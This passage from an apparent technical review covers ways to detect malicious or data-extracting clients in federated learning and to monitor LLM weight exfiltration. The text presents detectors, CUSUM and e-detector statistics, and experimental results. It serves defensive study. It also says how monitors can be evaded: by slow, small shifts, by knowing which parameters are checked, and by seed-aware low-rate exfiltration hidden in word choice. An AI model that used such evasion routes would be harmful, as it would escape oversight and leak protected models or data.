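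FLANDERS assumes that honest training is more predictable than poisoning. Gabrielli and colleagues tested it on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs). All 100 clients took part in each of 50 rounds, and their data contained different mixes of image classes. The attacker controlled a new random selection of clients every round and used one of four attacks, all meant to ruin the model's overall performance. One added large random noise, and the other three calculated their changes more carefully.

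With 20 malicious clients out of 100, FLANDERS flagged all of them and no honest clients in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The other three involved the OPT attack, which searches for a harmful change that the server's aggregation rule will still accept. Against OPT, precision and recall were both 0.13 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.58 on CIFAR-10. At 0.13, the filter caught two or three of the 20 attackers in a typical round, fewer than the four expected from choosing 20 clients at random, and discarded about 17 honest clients.

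With 80 malicious clients, FLANDERS detected every attacker, including those using OPT. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that OPT makes larger changes when it controls most of the clients. The size of the change strongly affects the anomaly score. In a smaller test on MNIST, malicious clients that added random noise had an average score of 211, compared with 1.20 for honest clients. With OPT, the averages were 0.64 for malicious clients and 0.54 for honest ones.

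Precision equals recall in every reported result, so the filter flagged as many clients as there were attackers. The results therefore show how well the score ranks clients, but not how many false alarms an operator would get without knowing the number of attackers, or in a run that has none.

FLDetector, an older method that also checks whether clients behave consistently over time, did no better than chance in these tests. The comparison favours FLANDERS, because FLDetector works best when the same clients are malicious throughout. FLANDERS suits groups of tens or hundreds of clients better than millions of phones, because the same phone rarely appears in consecutive rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues found that a client can defeat the filter if it knows exactly which parameters the server checks.

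### Watching the reported loss

Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, don't inspect the updates at all. Each client reports its average training loss $\ell$, and the server calculates the relative change since the last round:

$$\text{change}_k^{(t)} = \frac{\left|\ell_k^{(t)} - \ell_k^{(t-1)}\right|}{\ell_k^{(t-1)} + \epsilon}$$

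The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if this number is above an upper threshold, or below a lower threshold while the loss itself is still high. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01, a client whose loss falls from 0.80 to 0.72 has a change of 0.1, which is normal. A jump from 0.80 to 2.00 gives 1.5, which might indicate poisoning. A fall from 0.800 to 0.798 gives 0.0025, and the client may not really be training. The server gives a flagged client less weight for a fixed number of rounds, then restores its full weight if it isn't flagged again.

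In a small experiment, five clients trained on MNIST for 20 rounds, and one of them reported false losses. The final model's accuracy was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 without it. Bhaskar and colleagues don't say how often the method flagged the malicious client or how often it flagged the other four.

It is also unclear why accuracy was so low without the defence. Ordinary federated averaging doesn't use the reported losses to combine the models, so a false report alone can't harm the combined model. The malicious client must have also done something else, or the experiment used the losses in a way the paper doesn't describe. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how well loss monitoring detects anything.

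A more basic weakness of this check for detecting extraction is that clients report their own losses, and a passive client can truthfully report a normal one. An honest manufacturer that has just started making a new component, however, may report a sudden jump in loss because its data has changed.

### Honest clients with unusual data

False alarms are common because an update reflects the client's data. A children's hospital will pull a diagnostic model in a different direction from hospitals that treat mostly adults, and their models can drift further apart as they take more local steps. A high anomaly score may mean that a client is malicious, or that it has data the others lack, which may be the reason they wanted it to join.

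Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, measured how often defences flag honest clients. They trained image classifiers with 20 clients that held different mixes of classes, and four of the clients tried to plant a backdoor. These are some of the results for the simplest of their three attacks:

| Defence | Malicious clients caught, CIFAR-10 | Honest clients flagged, CIFAR-10 | Malicious clients caught, CIFAR-100 | Honest clients flagged, CIFAR-100 |
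|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 100% | 31.9% |
| Snowball (shortened version) | 100% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 100% | 6.2% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 99.3% | 5.9% |

FLAME caught nearly every malicious client but also flagged about five of the 16 honest ones in each round, and Snowball flagged 14 of the honest ones. Their false-alarm rates are the same on both datasets, which suggests that they discard a nearly fixed number of clients regardless of their updates. AlignIns, which caught the Loss Landscape Poisoning client without rejecting anyone else, flagged a larger share of the honest clients than of the malicious ones on CIFAR-10, so an operator can't assume that a detector that works in one federation will work in another.

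FedSurrogate, Abacha and colleagues' own method, deals with unusual data in several ways. It compares updates by cosine rather than by norm, because norms vary with the amount of data a client has. It looks for outliers only in the layers where clients disagree most, since backdoors tend to concentrate in a few layers. It then checks suspects again, using a score averaged over rounds so that one odd round counts for less. The paper is inconsistent about this score, because it says that honest clients score high but its procedure clears the suspects with low scores.

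If a client remains under suspicion, the server keeps most of its update, replaces only the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client, and gives the result less weight. An honest client flagged by mistake still contributes something. But at a false-alarm rate of 9.1%, the server would flag one or two honest clients per round, or about 145 false alarms over the experiment's 100 rounds. Averaging over rounds also can't clear an honest client whose data is always unusual.

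Another approach is to give the server its own data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) uses a small dataset on the server both to train the model and to filter updates, and this data doesn't have to match the clients' data closely. *FedGuard* (2025), however, reports that defences based on trusted data or on similarity between updates work much less well when clients' data differs greatly. It instead builds a detector on membership inference, which is sensitive to biases that arise in training.

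### Detecting manipulation and detecting curiosity

All of these tests involved clients that wanted to change the model. Li, Cheng and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper that small changes to an update have little effect once the server averages it with the others. An attacker that wants to do serious damage therefore has to send a very different update and risk detection.

A client that only wants to read the model loses nothing by sending ordinary updates. It would therefore pass every check described above as often as an honest client with the same data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) listed preventing "model leakage to unintended clients" among the reasons to detect abnormal behaviour, but they tested only attacks that damage the model, so their experiments provide no evidence that the method prevents such leakage.

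*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "maliciously curious client" for a participant that manipulates the training in order to read more. ("Byzantine" usually describes a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) In the paper's threat model, one client attacks alone and the server is trustworthy. The attacker knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, but can't see the other clients' data or individual updates. It can send any update it likes, and if the operator excludes it, it may rejoin under another name.

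The client uses gradient inversion on the combined update to reconstruct the others' images. It then sends a harmful update of its own. The harm has a purpose, because gradients tend to reveal more about the data when a model is poorly trained, and sabotage keeps the model in that state. Yue and colleagues derive a limit on the average reconstruction error in round $k$, which in simplified form is

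$$\text{error} \le C\left(\rho_0\sqrt{f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})} + \rho_1 \sigma + e_0\right)$$

Here $f(w_0) - f(w_{k+1})$ is how far the training loss has fallen since the start, $\sigma$ is the amount of privacy noise and $e_0$ is the initial error. $C$ is a constant, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ grow with the number of rounds. If sabotage stops the loss from falling, the first term stays small. But this is only an upper limit, and lowering it allows better reconstructions without guaranteeing them, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

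Yue and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with ten clients whose data differed sharply. Each client took five local steps per round, with 100 images in each batch. The researchers compared passive listening with three kinds of sabotage: reversing the update, sending random noise and planting a backdoor. All three led to lower reconstruction errors than passive listening, and reversing the update generally worked best.

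This attacker's reversed updates cut the final accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, and its backdoor cut accuracy to 57.3%. An operator would notice that something was wrong, even if it couldn't tell who was responsible. Reversed updates are also among the easiest for a detector to identify, and the 2020 autoencoder had F1 scores of 0.97 or more against them. Yue and colleagues measured reconstruction errors but not how often a defence identified the malicious client. A good detector would probably catch this attacker.

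### When a defence makes reconstruction easier

Operators can also defend the model without identifying anyone. Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't influence much. One version takes the median of each parameter. Another, Krum, chooses the single update that is closest to its neighbours. With $M$ clients and $a$ suspected attackers, each client's Krum score is

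$$\text{Krum}_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_k$ contains the $M - a - 2$ clients nearest to client $k$. The lowest score wins. For the five clients in the table and one suspected attacker, the server adds up the squared distances to each client's two nearest neighbours. Client 1 scores 0.16, clients 2 and 3 score 0.40, and clients 4 and 5 score 16.08. Krum therefore uses client 1's update and ignores the rest.

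This keeps out client 5's sabotage, but it also removes the privacy that comes from averaging. The whole change in the shared model is now client 1's update, so any other client can recover that update exactly.

Yue and colleagues tested Krum, the median, DnC and FreqFed as defences. DnC discards the clients that lie furthest out along the main direction in which the updates vary. FreqFed converts the updates into frequencies, much as image compression does, and keeps the largest cluster of similar clients. When the attacker was a passive client, reconstruction was easier with these defences than with none. There was no sabotage to remove, so the defences limited or discarded honest contributions and slowed the training. Accuracy fell by 7 to 25 percentage points, depending on the defence and dataset.

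The results were mixed when the attacker reversed its updates. On Fashion-MNIST, the median blocked the sabotage and made reconstruction harder. DnC raised the model's accuracy on the same dataset from 45.6% to 60.9%, but it could also make reconstruction easier. An operator that checked only the model's accuracy would miss this side effect.

Privacy noise added by the clients didn't reliably help either. During the first 20 rounds, more noise let the attacker reconstruct images more accurately, apparently because it slowed the training. The strongest noise gave better protection later. When the attacker reversed its updates or planted a backdoor, the images were still easier to reconstruct with noise and Krum combined than with no defence.

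Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence can improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%, but this is a relative improvement on images that were poor to begin with. After ten rounds with the network's default starting values, a passive client's error was 0.291 on MNIST and 0.392 on Fashion-MNIST. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a plain grey rectangle would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. Planting a backdoor lowered the client's errors only to 0.278 and 0.388. Some reconstructions from the first round have recognisable shapes, but these are small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. The experiments show that defending the model can weaken privacy, but not that this attack would recover useful records from a real federation.

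The usual response to an anomaly also does not stop extraction. A filter such as FLANDERS leaves a suspicious update out of the average, but the client can still receive the next model and study it. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop sending the model to that client and check identities well enough to keep it from rejoining under another name.

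## Sequential change-point tests

Most checks in the previous section test each round separately. A client whose updates are only slightly unusual can pass such a check in every round, even though a hundred slightly unusual updates in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed. Sequential change-point tests add up this evidence across rounds and raise an alarm once there is enough of it. They come from factory inspection, where inspectors want to detect quickly that a machine has slipped slightly out of adjustment, without stopping the line unnecessarily.

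An operator who uses such a test has to balance the false-alarm interval against the detection delay. The false-alarm interval, written $\gamma$, is the average number of rounds before an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the average number of rounds between the start of the misbehaviour and the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm lengthens both.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

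The statistician E. S. Page proposed the best-known of these tests, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from the likelihood ratio. Suppose the operator calculates one score $x_t$ for a client in each round, such as the distance of its update from the median. While the client behaves normally, its scores follow a probability density $f_0$. From some unknown round onwards they follow a different density, $f_1$. The evidence in one score is the log-likelihood ratio

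$$z_t = \log \frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

which is positive if the score is more likely after a change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. If the change happened in round $k$, the total evidence by round $t$ is the sum of $z_k$ to $z_t$. The operator doesn't know $k$, so it uses whichever starting round gives the largest sum:

$$W_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t+1} \; \sum_{i=k}^{t} z_i$$

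The case $k = t+1$ means that no change has happened yet, and its sum is zero. The operator doesn't have to recalculate all these sums every round. The best sum up to round $t$ either extends the best sum up to round $t-1$ or starts again from zero, so

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The operator raises an alarm the first time $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$, and needs to store only one number per client. Without the reset at zero, a client with a long honest history would build up a large negative total, and any later misbehaviour would have to offset all of it before the total became positive.

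The formula is simple if the scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose the operator has scaled them so that an honest client's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and misbehaviour raises the mean by $\mu$. Then

$$z_t = \mu x_t - \frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

For $\mu = 0.5$, the evidence in each round is half the score minus 0.125. Six rounds might look like this:

| Round | Score | Evidence | Running total |
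|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.625 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.425 | 1.175 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.275 | 0.900 |

A realistic threshold for this test is about 7, so these rounds are far from triggering an alarm. A single round could trigger one only if its score were more than 14 standard deviations above normal.

### False alarms, delay and optimality

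After the change, the average evidence per round is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_1\left[\log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the average over scores that follow $f_1$. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a mean shift of $\mu$ standard deviations, $D = \mu^2/2$.

The total then climbs by about $D$ per round and reaches the threshold after roughly $b/D$ rounds. Before the change, the average evidence is negative, so the total can reach the threshold only by luck. Wang and Xie show that this takes at least $e^b$ rounds on average. Raising the threshold by 1 therefore makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, but adds only about $1/D$ rounds to the delay. A threshold of $\log \gamma$ (the natural logarithm) is always high enough for a false-alarm interval of $\gamma$,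 and it leads to the first-order formula

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}$$

The actual delay also depends on when the misbehaviour starts and what the earlier scores happened to be. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test with a given false-alarm interval has the shortest delay for every possible starting time. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging tests by their worst case instead. His criterion is to minimise

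$$\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T - \nu + 1)^+ \,\big|\, x_1, \dots, x_{\nu-1}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \gamma$$

Here $T$ is the round of the alarm and $\nu$ is the round of the change. $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average when the change happens in round $\nu$, and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ is the average when no change happens. The plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The two suprema give the longest average delay over all starting rounds and all possible earlier scores. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the running total is zero as the misbehaviour starts.

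Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves the first-order delay, and that no test can improve on it as $\gamma$ becomes very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result that holds for any $\gamma$. If the operator sets CUSUM's threshold so that the false-alarm interval is exactly $\gamma$, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*). This result requires independent scores and known distributions before and after the change.

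The worst-case approach suits a security problem. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that Lorden's criterion applies when the start of the change may depend, in an unknown way, on everything observed so far. This includes the case of a client that waits for a good moment to start extracting data.

*Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) points out that CUSUM is almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually, which is why the theory only limits how often false alarms happen. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in a run of 100 rounds is roughly 1%.

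### A worked example, for one client and for fifty

If the false-alarm interval is 10,000 rounds and a client's misbehaviour raises its average score by half a standard deviation, then $D = 0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ and $\log 10{,}000 = 9.21$, so the first-order formula gives a delay of about 74 rounds.

That estimate is too high, partly because a threshold of 9.21 is more cautious than the operator needs. A closer estimate treats the running total as Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps:

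$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^b - b - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{e^{-b} + b - 1}{D}$$

Statisticians had long used these formulas as approximations. Ramtin and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, they become exact as the change gets smaller. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the first formula gives a threshold of 7.14, and the second then gives a delay of about 49 rounds. In practice an operator would set the threshold by simulation, because real scores change in steps and can overshoot it.

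Checking each round separately would take far longer to detect a shift. To have the same false-alarm interval, the check would have to flag only scores above 3.72, which a client whose scores have shifted by half a standard deviation exceeds about once in 1,550 rounds.

If the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, $D$ is 0.005. The Brownian formulas then give a threshold of 4.01 and a delay of about 605 rounds. The first-order formula gives a delay of 1,842 rounds, so it is inaccurate for small changes.

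The operator normally has to watch many clients at once. With 50 clients and a separate test for each, a false-alarm interval of 10,000 rounds per client would mean a false alarm somewhere in the federation about every 200 rounds. To get one only every 10,000 rounds overall, the operator has to set each client's interval to 500,000. This is what happens to the delay, in rounds:

| Mean shift (standard deviations) | $D$ | First-order, $\gamma$ = 10,000 | Brownian, $\gamma$ = 10,000 | First-order, $\gamma$ = 500,000 | Brownian, $\gamma$ = 500,000 |
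|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | 105 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 | 605 | 2,624 | 1,366 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 5,640 | 262,000 | 48,300 |

For a shift of 0.5, having fifty times as many clients therefore increases the delay by only 31 rounds. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) studies this arrangement, with one CUSUM for each of $N$ streams and an alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. If the possible shifts are known and equal, its delay exceeds the best achievable one by at most $(2/\mu^2)\log N$ as the false-alarm interval grows, which is also 31 rounds for 50 clients and a shift of 0.5.

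Even an 80-round delay is long in federated learning. The federated version of Loss Landscape Poisoning ran for 80 rounds, so the alarm would arrive as the attack finished. The delay also counts only rounds in which the client takes part. If the operator selects each client for one round in ten, a client needs about 800 rounds of the run to take part in 80.

The delay is shorter when an attack changes the client's scores a lot. A shift of two standard deviations gives a delay of six or seven rounds, even with the correction for 50 clients. The size of the shift in a real extraction attack would depend on the attack and the score.

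### Why training data breaks the assumptions

CUSUM's guarantees require the operator to know how scores behave before and after a change. Not knowing the second distribution is the smaller problem. The operator can choose the smallest change worth detecting and design the test for that. Alternatively, it can use a generalised likelihood ratio test, which tries every possible size of change as well as every starting round:

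$$\max_{1 \le k \le t} \; \sup_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=k}^{t} \log \frac{f_1(x_i; \theta)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter that describes the change, such as the size of a mean shift. This usually takes more memory and computation as the run goes on, so Wang and Xie describe versions that use only a window of recent rounds, or that estimate the change during the run and use that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM formula.

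Not knowing how honest scores behave is more serious, because the false-alarm interval depends on their distribution, which changes during training. As the model learns, losses fall and updates usually shrink, and clients with different data may move further apart. If an honest client's average score gradually rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average evidence per round in the test designed for a shift of 0.5 becomes zero instead of negative. By the Brownian approximation, the false-alarm interval then falls from 10,000 rounds to about 200.

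Rounds are not independent either. Each update starts from the model produced by previous updates, and many clients train on the same records repeatedly, so a client with a high score in one round may well have a high score in the next. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, a similar calculation gives a false-alarm interval of about 180 rounds, even though the average score hasn't changed.

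Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023) give the underlying reason in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring in the Internet of Federated Things*. Updates are intermediate steps in solving an optimisation problem, and no convincing probability model describes them. An operator could first subtract the expected trend from the scores, but the guarantee would then depend on the trend forecast. The two remedies below don't require a detailed model of the scores.

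### FedRR: ranking the clients

FedRR, a two-phase method from Xie and colleagues, replaces each client's score with its rank among all the clients in that round. If the whole group's scores drift up or down together, the ranks don't change.

In the first phase, the server collects updates from a start-up period in which it assumes every client is honest. Updates to a large neural network tend to lie close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the network has parameters. The server uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of this space, keeps enough of them to account for, say, 95% or 99% of the variation, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $B$.

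In the second phase, the server goes through these steps every round:

1. For each client, it calculates the part of the update that the main directions can't explain. The length of this part is the client's residual:

$$r_k = \left\| \Delta_k - B B^\top \Delta_k \right\|$$

2. It ranks the $K$ clients by residual, so that rank $K$ goes to the largest.

3. It turns each rank $R_k$ into a number that follows a standard normal distribution if the client is honest:

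$$Z_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{R_k - U}{K}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps between ranks.

4. It updates a CUSUM for each client, where $d$ is a constant that sets how large a change the test looks for:

$$S_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; S_k + Z_k - \tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

5. If the largest $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $H$, it raises an alarm and names that client.

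Using ranks makes the false-alarm interval predictable. Xie and colleagues prove that if all the clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, every ordering of the clients is equally likely in each round, and the orderings in different rounds are independent. This holds however the updates are distributed. The operator can therefore find the threshold before training by simulating random orderings. The simulation covers all the clients together, so FedRR needs no separate correction for their number.

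They tested FedRR on MNIST with five clients and a network of 4.3 million parameters. The first 50 rounds were honest. One client then began an attack: it gave 1 in 250 of its training examples a wrong label, added noise to its images, or added noise to the parameters it returned. For comparison, they ran the same ranking and CUSUM on the norms of the updates instead of the residuals. With a false-alarm interval of 30 rounds and $d = 0.5$, the average numbers of rounds to an alarm were:

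| Attack | FedRR | Same test on norms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Noise in images | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Noise in parameters | 4.3 | 22.3 |

FedRR is nearly as fast as its design allows. With these settings, a client that ranks highest in every round adds an average of 1.15 to its total, so even that client would need three or four rounds to reach the threshold of 3.28. The norm is poor at detecting noise in the parameters. It takes 22 rounds to raise an alarm, which is not much shorter than the 30 rounds between false alarms.

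A false-alarm interval of 30 rounds is too short for most real uses. Xie and colleagues chose it because the network took so long to train. An operator would get two or three false alarms in an 80-round run, but a longer interval would delay detection. All three attacks tested were poisoning attacks, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about extraction. A client using Loss Landscape Poisoning might have a large residual, because its updates point in an unusual direction.

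The assumption that all clients have similar data is harder to accept. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals might rank highest in every round, and FedRR would then flag it as the attacker within about four rounds. Xie and colleagues call this a major limitation. They suggest looking for a score that has the same distribution for all honest clients even when their data differs, but they don't offer one. Their proof also assumes that each client has new data in every round. If clients reuse a fixed dataset, as they usually do, a client whose records happen to produce slightly larger residuals may keep ranking high.

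### E-detectors: a limit on the average

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) presents a method that needs only a class $\mathcal{P}$ of all the ways honest scores might behave, which can be as broad as "the average is never above 0.2". It doesn't need a model of honest scores, and the scores don't have to follow the same distribution from round to round.

An e-detector is a running quantity $M_t$ that is never negative and satisfies

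$$\mathbb{E}_P[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\tau]$$

for every $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ and every stopping time $\tau$, meaning any rule for stopping that uses only what has happened so far. In words, if nothing has changed, the quantity can't be larger on average than the number of rounds that have passed. The operator raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $\gamma$. At that moment $M_\tau$ is at least $\gamma$, so the average number of rounds before a false alarm must also be at least $\gamma$. This holds exactly for any $\gamma$, and for every kind of honest behaviour in the class.

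Shin and colleagues build e-detectors from a factor $L_t$ that the operator calculates from each new score. It must never be negative and, as long as nothing has changed, its average given all the earlier rounds must be no more than 1. Two versions are

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_t = L_t \max(M_{t-1}, 1)$$

with $M_0 = 0$. The version on the right resembles CUSUM, with multiplication in place of addition. If the operator knows both distributions and uses the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$ as the factor, this version is the classical CUSUM on a different scale. The version on the left resembles an older alternative, the Shiryaev-Roberts test. Shin and colleagues recommend it when both versions use $\gamma$ as the threshold, because it always raises the alarm at least as early and has the same guarantee.

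The test can be compared to a gambler who stakes one new coin each round on the claim that the client has started to misbehave, and bets all earlier winnings again. While the client is honest, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so after 500 rounds the gambler has put in 500 coins and can expect to hold at most 500. If the gambler holds 10,000 coins much sooner than that, it is evidence that the client's behaviour has changed.

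For example, suppose a client's score is always between 0 and 1, and an honest client's average is at most 0.2. The operator can use

$$L_t = 1 + (x_t - 0.2)$$

If every score is 0.2, the factor is always 1, so $M_t$ counts the rounds and the alarm comes in round 10,000. If the score rises to 0.7 and stays there, the factor is 1.5 and the alarm comes within 21 rounds.

Scores in this example can become more or less variable as the model learns, and they can depend on earlier rounds, as long as their average given those rounds stays at or below 0.2. The operator can also change the limit from round to round if it sets each limit before seeing that round's score. This deals with both problems that break CUSUM's guarantee.

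The 0.2 limit makes the test less sensitive. If a client normally averages 0.05 and misbehaviour raises that to 0.15, the average stays below the limit and evidence doesn't build up on average. A tighter limit would catch this client but might wrongly flag others. The operator also has to choose the limit, and if it is too low for a children's hospital, the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover that hospital.

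Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the score differences from the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games between 2010 and 2018. The test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points and that the team's average difference before any improvement was −1 or lower.

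Both remedies need honest data to start from, either to find the main directions or to choose a limit. If that data already contains misbehaviour, the test may treat it as normal.

### Small changes and a cap on leakage

With all of these methods, a smaller change in a client's scores takes longer to detect, until the delay becomes comparable with the false-alarm interval. Ramtin and colleagues prove this for CUSUM, and since CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay under its assumptions, no other test can avoid this delay. The delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$ when the size of the change is fixed, but in proportion to $\gamma$ when the change is sufficiently small.

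For a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation (the bottom row of the table above), the first-order formula gives a detection delay of 184,000 rounds. This cannot be right, because the test raises a false alarm every 10,000 rounds even without a shift. The Brownian formula gives 5,640 rounds. A misbehaving client would then set off an alarm less than twice as quickly as an honest one, so an alarm would be weak evidence of misbehaviour.

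*Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations of a federation without a central server. Halfway through a run of 500 rounds, the parameters of five of the ten clients shifted by a fixed amount. The test detected a shift of 0.5 in 17% of runs and a shift of 1 in 97%, and raised a false alarm in 4.6% of runs without an attack. It detected every shift of 3, after about 85 rounds on average, compared with about 160 for a shift of 1. The simulations used statistical models under attack by half the clients, so the exact numbers are weak evidence of how the test would perform on neural networks.

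Slow extraction can leak more data in total than fast extraction because it takes longer to detect. Ramtin and colleagues also calculate the total damage before the alarm, which is the damage per round multiplied by the detection delay. If the damage per round is proportional to the size of the shift in the scores, for example, the total is greatest when the shift is so small that the delay is comparable with the false-alarm interval.

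For this reason an operator also needs a cap on how much can leak in one round. If the cap is $c$, then

$$\text{average leakage before the alarm} \le c \times \text{detection delay}$$

The test limits the number of rounds before an extraction is detected, and the cap limits the data lost in each round. Without a cap, even a delay of one round may be too long. The passive attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, for example, needed only one round.

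Differential privacy can provide such a cap for individual records. Under the simplest accounting rule, the $\varepsilon$ values of successive rounds add up. If each round has $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total after the 49 rounds needed to detect a shift of 0.5 is 0.49, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ that limits one record's influence is about 1.6. After the 605 rounds needed to detect a shift of 0.1, the total is 6.05 and the factor is about 420. More careful accounting gives lower totals over many rounds, but the noise needed for such a small $\varepsilon$ per round may make the model less accurate. For the model itself, limits on outbound traffic can serve as the cap.

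The cap matters most with a passive client, for which $D$ is zero. The operator's only ways to limit what this client learns are the cap and the number of rounds the client joins. In a run of 100 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per round, the total $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the factor is about 2.7, whether or not the operator suspects anything.

An operator can also use a sequential test to check the cap. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an audit of a single private training run that uses 10,000 artificial records, known as canaries. During training, the auditor records what the clipped and noisy gradients reveal about each canary, and averages this into one score per canary. The test then compares the scores of canaries that were in the training data with those of canaries that weren't, to check whether the run leaks more than its guarantee allows. The larger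 the violation, the sooner the test stops. The test can show that the protection is faulty, but not that a particular client is exploiting the fault.

### Tests against extraction itself

No published experiment appears to have run a sequential test against a client or insider extracting data from a training run. The closest work concerns finished models.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) considers a compromised server that answers users' prompts and hides pieces of the model's weights in its choice of words. The model's owner can replay each prompt on a trusted machine with the same random seed and check whether the words match. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of normal responses contained at least one, so a single mismatch does not show that the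 server is leaking weights.

Their test therefore looks at how hard each mismatch is to explain by numerical noise. It defines seven events, from "any mismatch" to "a mismatch that noise would very rarely cause", and uses normal responses to find an upper limit $q$ on how often each event should occur. After every response, it multiplies the evidence for each event by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ is a stake that the test chooses from earlier responses. The test raises an alarm when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. This is the same betting idea as in an e-detector, but the gambler puts in money only once, at the start. The guarantee is also stricter. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that normal traffic continues to resemble the traffic used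 to set the limits.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four language models by resampling 250 responses into 1,000 streams for each setting. When the attacker didn't know the random seed, the test raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and never for normal traffic. An earlier rule, which they set to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" word, never detected this attack and raised false alarms in every normal stream.

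Attackers were harder to detect when they knew the seed. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token (a word or part of a word), after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none that leaked 0.030 bits per token, because that model's normal responses contained more mismatches of the kind that noise rarely causes. A cap at that rate would be more useful for protecting large secrets than small ones, because copying all 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 16 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400.

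*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measures how much an attacker's model improves before the provider detects the attack. The attacker spreads queries to a commercial model over 50 accounts and trains a small model on the answers. The provider compares each week's queries with those of past weeks, using real chatbot conversations as the normal traffic. With about 1,640 queries a week, a test that judged each week separately usually caught an undisguised campaign in the first week. By then the small model had gained 8.8 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark. The same test also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign.

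A sequential test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm typically took until the third week to detect the attacker. By then, the small model had improved by 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 points after 10,000 queries, so the attacker already had most of the benefit. Detection was also easier in this experiment than it would be for a large provider, because the attacker controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test.

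In both experiments, extraction left a trace in the answers or the queries that the defender could score. To use these tests on a training run, a defender would need a score that changes when someone extracts data.

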